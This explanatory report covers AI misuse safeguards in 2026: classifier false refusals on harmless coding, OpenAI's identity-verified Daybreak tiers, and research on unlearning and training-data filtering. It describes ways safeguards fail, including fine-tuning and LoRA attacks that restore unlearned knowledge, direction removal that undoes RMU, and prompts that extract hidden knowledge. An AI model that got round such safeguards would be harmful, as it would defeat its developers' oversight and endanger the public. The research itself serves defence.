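On cybersecurity, by contrast, Anthropic first made its safeguards stricter. Amazon had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* states that a new classifier blocked this technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding and debugging more often. Companies can lose customers over false refusals. Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

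With Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic reported 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes part of this drop to looser rules, which now let users look for software vulnerabilities but not develop ways to exploit them. The 60% figure therefore doesn't measure how much better the classifier became at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Anthropic's August post places dual-use biology in the category to be blocked, together with clearly harmful content. In the virus culture case, if the virology laboratory and the anonymous user send the same question, a classifier that reads only the exchange has to treat them alike, so making it more accurate would not settle the case.

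## Identity checks and restricted models at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

A company has to know who is asking before it can answer the virology laboratory and the anonymous user differently. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models on terms that depend on who the customer is. OpenAI has documented one such scheme in detail for computer security, which raises much the same problem. A hospital may have to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, to learn whether a flaw in its own software is dangerous, and an attacker needs the same program.

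OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals and more permissive models for a limited set of organisations. It later added tiers and offered users in the highest ones GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model fine-tuned for security work. In August it reorganised the scheme again. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers: Daybreak Blue, which offers general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, and Daybreak Red, which offers models that OpenAI has trained further on security.

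### From application to answer

Take the hospital again, whose security team now wants to test a suspected flaw in the software that stores patient records. Under OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, it would go through these steps:

1. The hospital fills in an intake form.
2. Persona, an identity-verification company, emails the contact named on the form and checks that the organisation is genuine.
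3. OpenAI runs its own checks and decides whether the hospital may use Blue, Red or both.
4. An administrator at the hospital turns access on for chosen staff, or for a chosen project if the hospital's own software will send the requests. Every control starts in the off position.
5. A member of the team signs in to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, turns on a Daybreak switch and sends the request. The hospital's software would instead set a field called `access_programs.cyber` to `daybreak_blue` or `daybreak_red`.
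6. The model answers with fewer refusals than usual, though some safeguards still apply.

By the fifth step, the request carries fields that software can check exactly, such as an organisation, a tier and the name of a model. OpenAI applies its standard safeguards if a request to GPT-6.1 Terra, a general-purpose model, leaves out the Daybreak field. But none of these fields records who owns the software under test. OpenAI's terms allow members to test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and a model can't verify ownership or permission by reading the conversation.

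OpenAI has a different process for researchers who work alone. They need an eligible paid plan, stronger account security and a physical security key before they can begin identity verification. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the verification includes checking a government identity document. OpenAI also considers what applicants intend to do and whether they are able to strengthen security more widely.

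For an organisation, the business check may replace identity checks on individual staff. Once OpenAI has decided that a hospital is trustworthy, for example, the hospital decides which of its employees to trust.

### What approval changes

By late November 2026, approval had these effects on some of the models in the scheme:

| Model | Without Daybreak | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
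| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard, unless the organisation also has Red | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after separate approval |

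Blue changes a filter setting. OpenAI's developer page *Daybreak Blue* describes it as an alias for the company's flagship general-purpose models, and the alias pointed to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI announced in August that Blue removes the system-level guardrails, which are the filters around the model, but it warns on its troubleshooting page that these filters can still block some requests after approval.

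The effect on some tasks is very large. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 5% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit (a demonstration that an attacker could use a flaw) without Blue and 90% with it. Removing a filter does not add capabilities to a model, so GPT-5.6 Sol already had this capability with the filter in place.

Blue made almost no difference on a set of more aggressive requests, such as chaining several exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, because the model itself refuses them. To reduce those refusals, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber from GPT-5.6 Sol and offered it through Red, where it completed 95.0% of the same requests.

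Most of that jump probably reflects fewer refusals, since the test counts how often a model responds. Results on tests of skill were mixed. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can write working exploits for known flaws. But on ExploitBench, a harder test built on Chrome's JavaScript engine, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue did best within the standard limit of 300 turns. The gap narrowed when both models had 600 turns.

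Red therefore controls access to a whole model. This works like a structural gate, because no prompt sent to GPT-5.6 Sol can reach the weights of GPT-5.6-Cyber. It is crude, though, because OpenAI has to keep and run a second complete model, and users without approval still have GPT-5.6 Sol, which has much of the same knowledge. No public document shows either OpenAI or Anthropic switching off parameters inside a shared model for a particular user, which is what researchers working on separately switchable capabilities have proposed.

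Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Fable is available to the public, while access to Mythos is restricted. Any capability Mythos has in biology or hacking must therefore also be in Fable's weights.

When Fable 5 fell back to a less capable model, different weights handled the request, but the fallback depended on the text of the request and not on who sent it. OpenAI also sends some security requests to a fallback model.

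### Who gets what from GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had classified it as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. This means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

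In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra found several previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack in 29 hours. Experts then found that the tested copy lacked some of the official release's protections, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to that release. Irregular, an outside security company, also found serious flaws with Astra but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, so the extent of the capability is not entirely settled.

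OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but restrict what it would do. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced security features, and Fortune (2026) described the group as a handful of partners. For everyone outside the trusted access programme, OpenAI's monitors block large-scale vulnerability searches and the development of chained exploits. For accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, Astra's stricter refusal training also blocks most of the dual-use security work it would normally do.

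In the system card's tests, Blue raised Astra's completion rate for proof-of-concept exploits from 2.4% to 92%. Most Blue members would not have seen this increase in practice, because Astra keeps its standard safeguards under Blue unless the organisation also has Red. OpenAI has said it is working to make Astra refuse less under Blue. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red outright.

OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, published on 5 November 2026, introduced a more specialised model. An organisation with Red needs separate approval to use it, and by default its software can call the model only from network addresses on an approved list. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Cyber outperforms Astra on most security tasks "even when Astra does not refuse the request", according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which relayed a report by CyberScoop. If so, restricting access to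 GPT-6 Cyber withholds some capability that Astra lacks, as well as answers that Astra would refuse to give.

### The laboratory's question

OpenAI's biology restrictions cover a case much like the failing virus culture. The Astra system card gives "troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment" as an example of help that the monitors restrict for ordinary users. Trusted Access for Biology Research can relax this restriction for vetted organisations, although monitoring continues and the highest-risk requests stay blocked.

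The model has the knowledge in either case. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested a pre-release version of Astra with the production classifiers off. Astra correctly answered 57.8% of the Virology Capabilities Test questions it did not refuse, the highest score SecureBio had recorded.

SecureBio also tested a configuration with safeguards, which allowed 95.3% of harmless requests and refused 82.9% of those SecureBio thought it should refuse. The remaining 17.1% got some kind of substantive answer, though such answers can differ a good deal in how dangerous they are.

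The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has also proposed vetting users, as the large AI companies have. In January 2026 it published a framework for managed access to biological AI tools, in which access depends on who the user is and what they need.

### Stolen accounts

Extra permissions make an account worth stealing. OpenAI announced that individual members of the security programme would need a hardware-backed passkey from 1 September 2026 or return to ordinary access, though its troubleshooting page gives existing members until 1 October. An earlier rule, in force from 1 June, required OpenAI's Advanced Account Security, which also accepted passkeys stored in software.

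A passkey replaces the password with two mathematically linked numbers, a public one that the website keeps and a private one that stays with the user. At each login, the website sends a new random message, the user's device signs it with the private number, and the website checks the signature with the public one. The signature is valid only for the site's real address, so a fake login page collects nothing that a thief could reuse.

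A hardware-backed passkey keeps its private number inside a physical key designed never to release it. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind the standard, carries an article that calls such a key "something no phishing email can steal".

OpenAI checks the make of each key when a member registers it, and a passkey on a phone or in a password manager does not count. Members who have lost their keys can start recovering the account with a saved recovery code, but must then wait 48 hours. Support staff can't bypass the process, which should stop a thief from talking them into resetting the account.

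However, each account needs two ways of signing in, and only one has to be a physical key. If the other is a passkey synced across the member's devices, an attacker would presumably target that one.

A passkey also protects only the login, so malware on a laptop whose owner has already signed in could send requests in the owner's name. Software that sends requests identifies itself with an API key, a string of characters that a thief can copy. The list of approved network addresses for GPT-6 Cyber reduces this risk, since a stolen key should not work from any other address.

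### Mistaken approvals and dishonest members

OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed Blue access from the affected individual accounts and apologised. The account holders had to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. The troubleshooting page doesn't describe the fault, so it is unclear whether anyone had gained access improperly. If someone had, the rest of the system would have treated them as a legitimate member.

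A genuine member may also misuse the access. At the hospital, a dishonest administrator could enable a friend's account, or an employee could sell answers to an outsider. OpenAI's terms forbid members from reselling access or passing it on to customers.

OpenAI plans for threats that include compromised trusted accounts, and it expects attackers to combine individually permissible steps across sessions and accounts. It therefore continues to monitor accounts after approval, using automated systems to flag suspicious ones for review, and can then restrict or ban them. This monitoring has the same difficulties as any filter because it depends on recognising harmful work from its text, although reviewers can look at a pattern of requests over time. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that the identity measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

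### Defenders and critics

The main argument for identity checks is that defenders would be worse off without them, because a company worried about attackers would have to leave its models' refusals in place for everyone. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models.

Speed matters in security research because an attacker may find the same flaw first. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security company SpecterOps, said that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to complete tasks that earlier models had failed at over several weeks of on-and-off attempts. OpenAI quoted him in its announcement, so he is hardly a neutral source. Outsiders could check other results. OpenAI's researchers used the model to find two flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that an attacker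 could have combined, and reported them to Google, which issued a fix. CyberScoop reported that GPT-6 Cyber found at least 81 new vulnerabilities in Firefox.

Not every defender can get these benefits. OpenAI doesn't accept applications for Red from individuals, so independent researchers generally can't get reduced refusals on Astra, even with a good record. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions. If OpenAI rejects an applicant's identity verification, its support staff can't overturn the decision or explain the checks behind it. Withholding an explanation may be sensible because it could help impostors, but it also leaves honest applicants with little idea of what to correct.

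Applicants also give up some privacy, because they have to tell OpenAI about their identity and professional work. This may deter researchers who have good reasons to stay anonymous. After approval, OpenAI can still retain what members send unless their organisation separately arranges for it not to. Customers can opt out of having future models trained on their Daybreak use, according to CyberScoop.

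Some security researchers told TechCrunch, according to The Vanguard USA, that the limits on Blue are too tight and put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. Those attackers don't have to apply for access, and an identity check can't stop someone who already has the weights, so any protection has to come from changing the weights or from what the model learned in the first place.

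## Unlearning a capability after training

In unlearning, a developer trains a finished model further until it performs badly on a chosen subject. The developer supplies a forget set, which is text on that subject, and a retain set, which is text on which the model should perform as well as before.

Unlearning began in privacy research, where a company may have to remove someone's records from a trained model. There, the forget set (the data to be unlearned) contains the actual records, and the ideal result is the model that training without them would have produced. A forget set for a capability is only a sample, because no developer can list every text that taught its model some virology. Unlearning therefore has to extend beyond the collected texts to the rest of the subject.

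Much of the work since 2024 has tested a method called RMU, which its inventors published together with a benchmark for measuring it.

### What the WMDP benchmark measures

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) set out to measure dangerous knowledge without publishing any. The WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) questions cover biology, computer security and chemistry. Each has four possible answers, so a model that guesses gets 25%. The first release had 4,157 questions and cost more than $200,000 to develop. The conference version has 3,668 questions.

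The questions cover knowledge that comes before building a weapon, is closely related to it or forms one part of it, but they do not ask how to build one. One question asks which mutation often arises as poliovirus adapts to cell culture. The team withheld another 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable substitute for the withheld ones.

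Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score on a multiple-choice test probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse. A high score is weaker evidence that a model can help, because the model may be unable to combine what it knows into steps that work. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that multiple-choice questions can miss hazards that only appear in longer tasks. Troubleshooting a virus culture over several days would be one example.

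### RMU's two loss terms

RMU stands for representation misdirection for unlearning. Most training methods compare a model's output with a desired output, but RMU works on the activations, the lists of numbers that represent each token partway through the network. Li and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the original model and train a second copy, comparing the two at one fairly early layer. The first of the two terms they minimise is the forget loss:

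L_forget = average over forget-set tokens t of ‖M_updated(t) − c·u‖²

M_updated(t) is the activation for token t in the copy under training. The software picks a random direction, u, once and keeps it throughout, and c sets how far along that direction the target lies. The double bars give the length of a vector, so the term is the squared distance between the activation and the target. It is smallest when every token of virology text has that same meaningless target as its activation.

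The retain loss keeps everything else in place:

L_retain = average over retain-set tokens t of ‖M_updated(t) − M_frozen(t)‖²

The training software minimises L_forget + α·L_retain, where α sets how much weight the retain loss gets.

Suppose a toy model has only two numbers in each activation, with u = (0.8, 0.6), c = 300 and α = 350. The target is then (240, 180). If a token in a virology paper starts at (3, 1), its forget loss is 237² + 179² = 88,210, and training pulls it towards the target. The later layers were trained to process numbers about the size of 3 and 1, so they can extract little useful information from 240 and 180. If a token in an encyclopedia article drifts from (2, 4) to (2, 5), its retain loss is 1, which is multiplied by α to give a penalty of 350.

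The size of the new activations seems to matter more than their direction. An earlier version of the method steered them in a chosen direction, but Li and colleagues found that a random vector of the same length worked equally well. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaces the random target with a direction associated with truthfulness. The resulting models unlearned the WMDP material and also scored higher on a test of truthful answers. The choice of target can therefore change behaviour unrelated to the forget set.

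RMU needs little training. Li and colleagues tried between 150 and 500 updates and changed only the MLPs in the chosen layer and the two layers before it. For biology, the forget set contained the research papers on which the WMDP questions were based, but not the questions. The retain set was Wikipedia text. The team had also collected harmless biology texts to use as a retain set, but RMU worked better with unrelated text, which did not restore the knowledge that the forget loss was removing.

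### The results in 2024

Li and colleagues tested RMU on three open models that were among the best of their size at the time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after unlearning. MMLU is a general test with 57 subjects, including virology and college biology.

| Model | WMDP biology | MMLU virology | MMLU college biology | MMLU overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 52.4 → 25.9 | 68.1 → 63.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
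| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 50.0 → 34.3 | 82.6 → 81.3 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

RMU brought the WMDP scores close to the level of random guessing and lowered the general test score by one or two points. The three older methods tested on Zephyr-7B did much worse. The best of them, SCRUB, reduced the biology score only to 43.8% and lowered the general score by seven points.

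The virology column shows that two of the three models fell to about the level of guessing on ordinary virology, so an anonymous user who asked about the failing virus culture would get less help than a textbook offers. Unlearning seems to do more damage to subjects closely related to the one removed. When Li and colleagues used RMU to remove law from Zephyr-7B, its jurisprudence score fell from 71.3% to 37.0%, whereas removing economics only reduced its econometrics score from 45.6% to 41.2%. They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the loss.

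Two further tests looked encouraging. Probes trained on the unlearned models' activations picked out the right answers only slightly more often than chance. The team also ran an automated search for a string of characters that would make Yi-34B answer a dangerous question. The search succeeded on the original model in fewer than 50 steps, while the unlearned one was still producing gibberish after 2,500. The search test used only two questions, one from biology and one from computer security.

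Hand-written prompts later worked better than the automated search. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, cite work in which such prompts drew harmful information out of an RMU model. They point out that probes on RMU models had found little, so a probe that finds nothing is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

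Li and colleagues had already found that fine-tuning defeats RMU. After they retrained an unlearned model on the cybersecurity forget set, its score on the WMDP security questions recovered. The knowledge may have stayed in the weights, or the model may have learned it again from the text.

Deeb and Roger designed a test that tells these apart. They used facts that do not help anyone guess one another, such as the years of major events in the 20th century:

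1. Apply unlearning to all the facts.
2. Split the facts into five groups of 157, and fine-tune the unlearned model on four of them.
3. Test the model on the fifth group.

Suppose the fifth group includes the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. A model that has really lost this date cannot work it out from the dates of other events. If the unlearned model does well on the whole fifth group after fine-tuning, unlearning must have left the answers in its weights.

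Deeb and Roger also define removal mathematically. Let Y be the true answer to a question, say 1948 or 1949, θ the weights of a model trained in a world where Y is the answer, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has removed the fact if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

I is the mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one quantity from another. If it is zero, even someone with unlimited skill could learn nothing from the weights about whether the training data said 1948 or 1949. Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it using accuracy on the fifth group.

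They ran the test mainly on Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Besides RMU, they tried gradient difference, which raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set, and training on wrong answers. To measure recovery, they gave the original model the same fine-tuning and divided the unlearned model's accuracy by the original's. For facts learned in pretraining, this recovery rate was at least 88% with every method when unlearning had reduced accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%.

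Most of the knowledge returned, but slightly less than the figure suggests, because guessing alone earns some marks. If the original model scored 65% on questions with four choices, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 57%. The recovered model would then have about four fifths of the original's lead over guessing.

Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, fine-tuning still restored most of the years the model had been made to forget.

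The result was different for invented birthdays, which the model was taught by fine-tuning and then made to unlearn. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which are easier to reverse. Testing unlearning on freshly taught facts may therefore make a method look better than it would on knowledge from pretraining. As a check on the test, a model that had never seen any of the birthdays scored at most 31.2% after learning the other groups.

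As with other fine-tuning tests, low recovery does not prove removal. Deeb and Roger note that their attack might fail if a method hid each fact in a separate part of the network. The test is also of little use for skills, because practising one coding problem helps with the next, and nobody can split a skill into independent pieces. This limitation matters for tasks such as diagnosing a failing virus culture, which take both facts and skill.

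Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) similarly concluded in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that current unlearning methods mostly hide dangerous knowledge, much as refusal training does, and leave it in the model.

### Why a little fine-tuning is enough

The design of RMU may partly explain why facts outside the fine-tuning data come back. RMU changes only the MLPs in three layers, and the model fails on all the virology texts for the same reason, the oversized activations. Fine-tuning on a few of these texts lowers the loss fastest by correcting the activations, which also improves the model's performance on every other virology text.

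*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a post on the forum LessWrong, supports this account. Removing a single direction from an RMU model's activations, without retraining, made the model mostly coherent again on hazardous subjects and restored much of its knowledge. Some of the knowledge was not recovered, so the oversized activations do not fully explain how RMU works.

The problem extends beyond RMU to any method that trains a model only on what it should output. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with an ideal case in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one small model on English and Korean text, and another, the oracle, on the English text alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to give the same probabilities as the oracle on text in both languages, until the two matched almost perfectly. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual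 model still learned the language much faster than the oracle did. The same thing happened with models that were supposed to add and subtract but not multiply or divide.

Many different settings of the weights can produce the same outputs. Training stops once the outputs are right, and the nearest setting that produces them usually keeps the computations behind the capability but suppresses them. A small further change to the weights is then enough to restore the capability. This explanation is only partial. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) calls the mechanism poorly understood and looks for the cause in the minor components of a model's activations, the patterns that account for little of their variation.

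The same paper warns that fine-tuning a model on harmless, unrelated tasks can also reverse unlearning by accident. A company that let customers fine-tune an unlearned model would have to retest each customer's version.

### Training against the attacker

If fine-tuning undoes unlearning, a developer can try to train a model that responds badly to fine-tuning. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, call their version TAR, for tampering attack resistance. It starts from a model that has already undergone ordinary unlearning and repeats the following steps:

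1. Fine-tune a temporary copy on restricted material, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how well the attacked copy does on that material.
3. Calculate which change to the copy's weights would make it do worse, and apply that change to the original model.
4. In the same update, push the original model to keep its performance and activations on harmless text.

As a formula, the training looks for weights θ that minimise

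λ_TR · average over attacks of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after the simulated attack, L_TR is low when the attacked copy performs badly, and the two λ values set the relative importance of the aims.

Much depends on how training measures the attacker's failure. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded a high loss on restricted text, the model learned to make the attacker's loss rise sharply during the first few steps and then fall again. They had more success rewarding uncertainty, so that the attacked copy would spread its probabilities evenly over the possible next tokens. With this objective, the simulated attacker eventually failed at every step.

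Tamirisa and colleagues tried up to 26 attacks on the finished models, varying the data, learning rates and training algorithms. They included some of these attacks because they had broken earlier versions of the method. They report that TAR withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning and was far more resistant than 12 other safeguards at a similar level of general ability. However, they assumed an attacker limited to a modest number of fine-tuning steps, such as 500, and did not consider jailbreaks.

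According to Deeb and Roger, TAR's own experiments showed that it is vulnerable to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, in which the attacker trains a small set of weights, such as a LoRA adapter, instead of the whole model. This takes less compute than full fine-tuning, so it is a realistic attack.

Deeb and Roger tested a related defence, RepNoise, which trains a model so that its activations on harmful text look like random noise. After trying many learning rates and training lengths, they reached the same accuracy as when they fine-tuned the original model. They expect similar searches to defeat other defences of this type. An attacker who holds the weights can try as many settings as the budget allows and needs only one to work, so a defence that has survived 26 attacks may still fail against another.

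An approach that needs less compute is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which searches for weights where the unlearning survives even the worst small change to them. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that one unlearning method combined with SAM matched the robustness of TAR and ran much faster. Matching TAR may not be enough, since both SAM and RepNoise lost much of their effect in experiments by Lee and colleagues as the attacks grew towards 500 steps.

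### Copying the unlearned model into new weights

In Lee and colleagues' experiment with the oracle, the bilingual model relearned Korean quickly because it still had its old weights. So they instead trained a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the oracle. It relearned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did.

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Developers already use it to make smaller and cheaper models. A developer without an oracle (a model trained without the unwanted data) can use an unlearned model as the teacher. If the teacher has unlearned Korean, its outputs show the student how to write English but contain almost nothing about Korean, and the student starts with no hidden knowledge of its own. Lee and colleagues tried this with three unlearning methods, including RMU. Every student resisted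 relearning much better than its teacher, and some came close to the oracle's resistance.

The quality of the teacher matters. RMU did less well on arithmetic, where the unlearned teacher solved only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems and still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems. A teacher made with MaxEnt, which trains a model to be maximally uncertain on the forget set, solved 80% and 1.3% respectively.

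Distilling into a completely new model costs about as much as training one from scratch. To reduce this, Lee and colleagues damage the unlearned model's weights and then repair them by distillation, a method they call UNDO. The damage follows a formula:

θ_perturbed = (1 − α)·θ_suppressed + α·β·N

N is random noise, β scales it, and α (unrelated to the α in RMU) sets how much of the old model to destroy. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.50 with a noise value of 0.20 becomes 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.212. An α of 0 leaves the model unchanged, while setting both α and β to 1 replaces it entirely with noise.

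More damage to the model made the unlearning more robust but took longer to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% as much compute. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a decision on every document.

On these figures, distillation suits a developer that has already trained its model. A developer starting from scratch would need to do both the original training and the distillation, which together take more computation than a single filtered training run. Lee and colleagues also measure computation in training steps, which leaves out the computation needed to run the teacher at every step.

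The large gains came from small models, with 100 million parameters in the language experiments, and from capabilities that are easy to separate, such as Korean and English, which overlap far less than virology and general biology. For a more realistic test, Lee and colleagues applied a mild version of UNDO (α = 0.25) to Gemma-2-2B, an open model with 2 billion parameters, and attacked it in seven ways. UNDO slowed the return of the WMDP knowledge in every case, but the model's MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average. Other methods offered a similar balance between robustness and general ability.

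The researchers think they trained too little, since the repair used text equal to only 0.015% of the original pretraining data. They may well be right, because a developer with the full data and far more computing power could repair the model more thoroughly. Nobody has yet shown this for WMDP in a model as large as the ones companies sell.

### Unlearning research in 2026

Researchers now expect new unlearning methods to be tested against attacks that earlier ones did not face. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) tests its method for removing toxic language against three such attacks. The first fine-tunes the model, once on 10 examples from the forget set and once on 1,000 from the retain set. The second removes the direction that unlearning added to the activations. The third is an automated search for prompts, adapted to defeat unlearning.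 The fine-tuning run on the retain set is especially informative because its examples are harmless and contain nothing that could re-teach the toxic behaviour.

Unlearning methods have changed more than the overall assessment of them. The July 2026 survey on cyber defence still describes relearning as a way to rapidly recover supposedly forgotten knowledge. Roland and colleagues, also writing that month, treat the weakness of unlearning after pretraining as a reason to separate capabilities during pretraining instead.

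Unlearning that withstands fine-tuning is becoming more urgent for open-weight models, which *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* puts only six to twelve months behind the leading closed models. If a developer relied on RMU before publishing a model's weights, an attacker could restore the removed capability with little more than a short fine-tuning job. Distillation looks more promising, but it takes nearly as much compute as retraining.

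### A second model for the laboratory

Unlearning can still be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. Someone with only query access has to find a prompt that recovers the capability, which should be harder than getting around a refusal, although hand-written prompts have succeeded against RMU. Li and colleagues suggest that a company selling fine-tuning apply unlearning after the customer's training, immediately before deploying the model.

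But an unlearned model has no setting for authorised users. The virology laboratory would get the same poor answer about its culture as the anonymous user, even if it had proved its identity. Li and colleagues therefore propose two models, an unlearned one for the public and the original for approved users such as virologists and security professionals.

This arrangement is a structural gate of the same kind as OpenAI's Daybreak Red. With RMU, the two versions differ only in a few layers, so a company could in principle store the shared layers once. It would still have to send each user's requests to the right version, and the number of versions grows quickly if permissions vary. If access to each of four subjects is granted separately, there are 16 possible combinations. The original model serves customers with access to all four, but each of the other 15 combinations needs its own round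 of unlearning and its own check for damage to neighbouring subjects.

The original model also has to remain on a server for the laboratory to use. A thief who copied it would have the full capability without any fine-tuning.

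## Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

Because unlearning leaves much of the knowledge in the model, a developer may do better never to teach it. Data filtering keeps chosen material out of the training data, so the weights never encode it. No prompt can extract a fact the model never learned, and anyone who stole the weights would have to train the model on the subject themselves. Roland and colleagues therefore describe separate models, each trained on differently filtered data, as a gold standard for access control.

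AI companies already filter some training data but publish little about it. OpenAI has said it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of an open-weight model, according to Fortune (2025). In the same article, Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI called the large AI companies "incredibly secretive" about such work. Her group and the UK government's AI Security Institute published the details of a large experiment in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). They trained models from scratch with and without the biology behind the WMDP questions.

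### The Deep Ignorance pipeline

The team started from the 24,453 papers that Li and colleagues had collected as the WMDP forget set for biology. Filtering then took three steps:

1. **Building a blocklist.** A language model extracted technical terms from about 15,000 of the papers and checked that each term was relevant to biological risk. The team dropped terms that were also common in ordinary biology papers, which left 6,178.
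2. **Searching for keywords.** Software searched every training document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the web text, went straight into the training data.
3. **Classifying the rest.** A small language model, fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents, read each flagged document in chunks. The software removed the document if any chunk scored above a threshold.

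In a test on labelled documents that included web pages, the keyword search caught 98% of the relevant ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The blocklist contains "filoviruses" and "coronaviruses", but also "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly". The classifier was meant to identify harmless documents that used such words, so that they could stay in the training data. Even the most compute-intensive version of the pipeline added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

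Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The first phase used 500 billion tokens from web pages, and the second used 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific papers and instructions. The team's strong filter removed every flagged document without using the classifier. This removed 8.4% of documents in the first phase and 9.4% in the second. The weak filter did the same in the first phase but used the classifier in the second, where it removed 5.0%. The team repeated a little of the remaining text for the filtered models so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

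### What the filtered models still knew

WMDP is partly guessable. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. They also used a second format, in which the model never sees the list of options and the software compares the probability the model assigns to each answer. Random guessing scores 25% in both formats.

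| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.0% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Both filtered models did about as well as guessing when the options were hidden. When the options were shown, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, possibly because ruling out implausible answers takes less knowledge than producing the right one. The filtered models' lower scores were not just due to unfamiliarity with multiple-choice tests, since extra practice in the format improved both the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one by about two percentage points.

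Filtering reduced general ability only slightly. The weak filter even raised the average score, mostly because of one test of predicting the last word of a passage. But the unfiltered model had limited knowledge to begin with. By comparison, Llama 3.1 8B, an open model of similar size, got 64.6% on the questions with options shown. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how much a filter would take away from a much stronger model.

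### Fine-tuning on the missing papers

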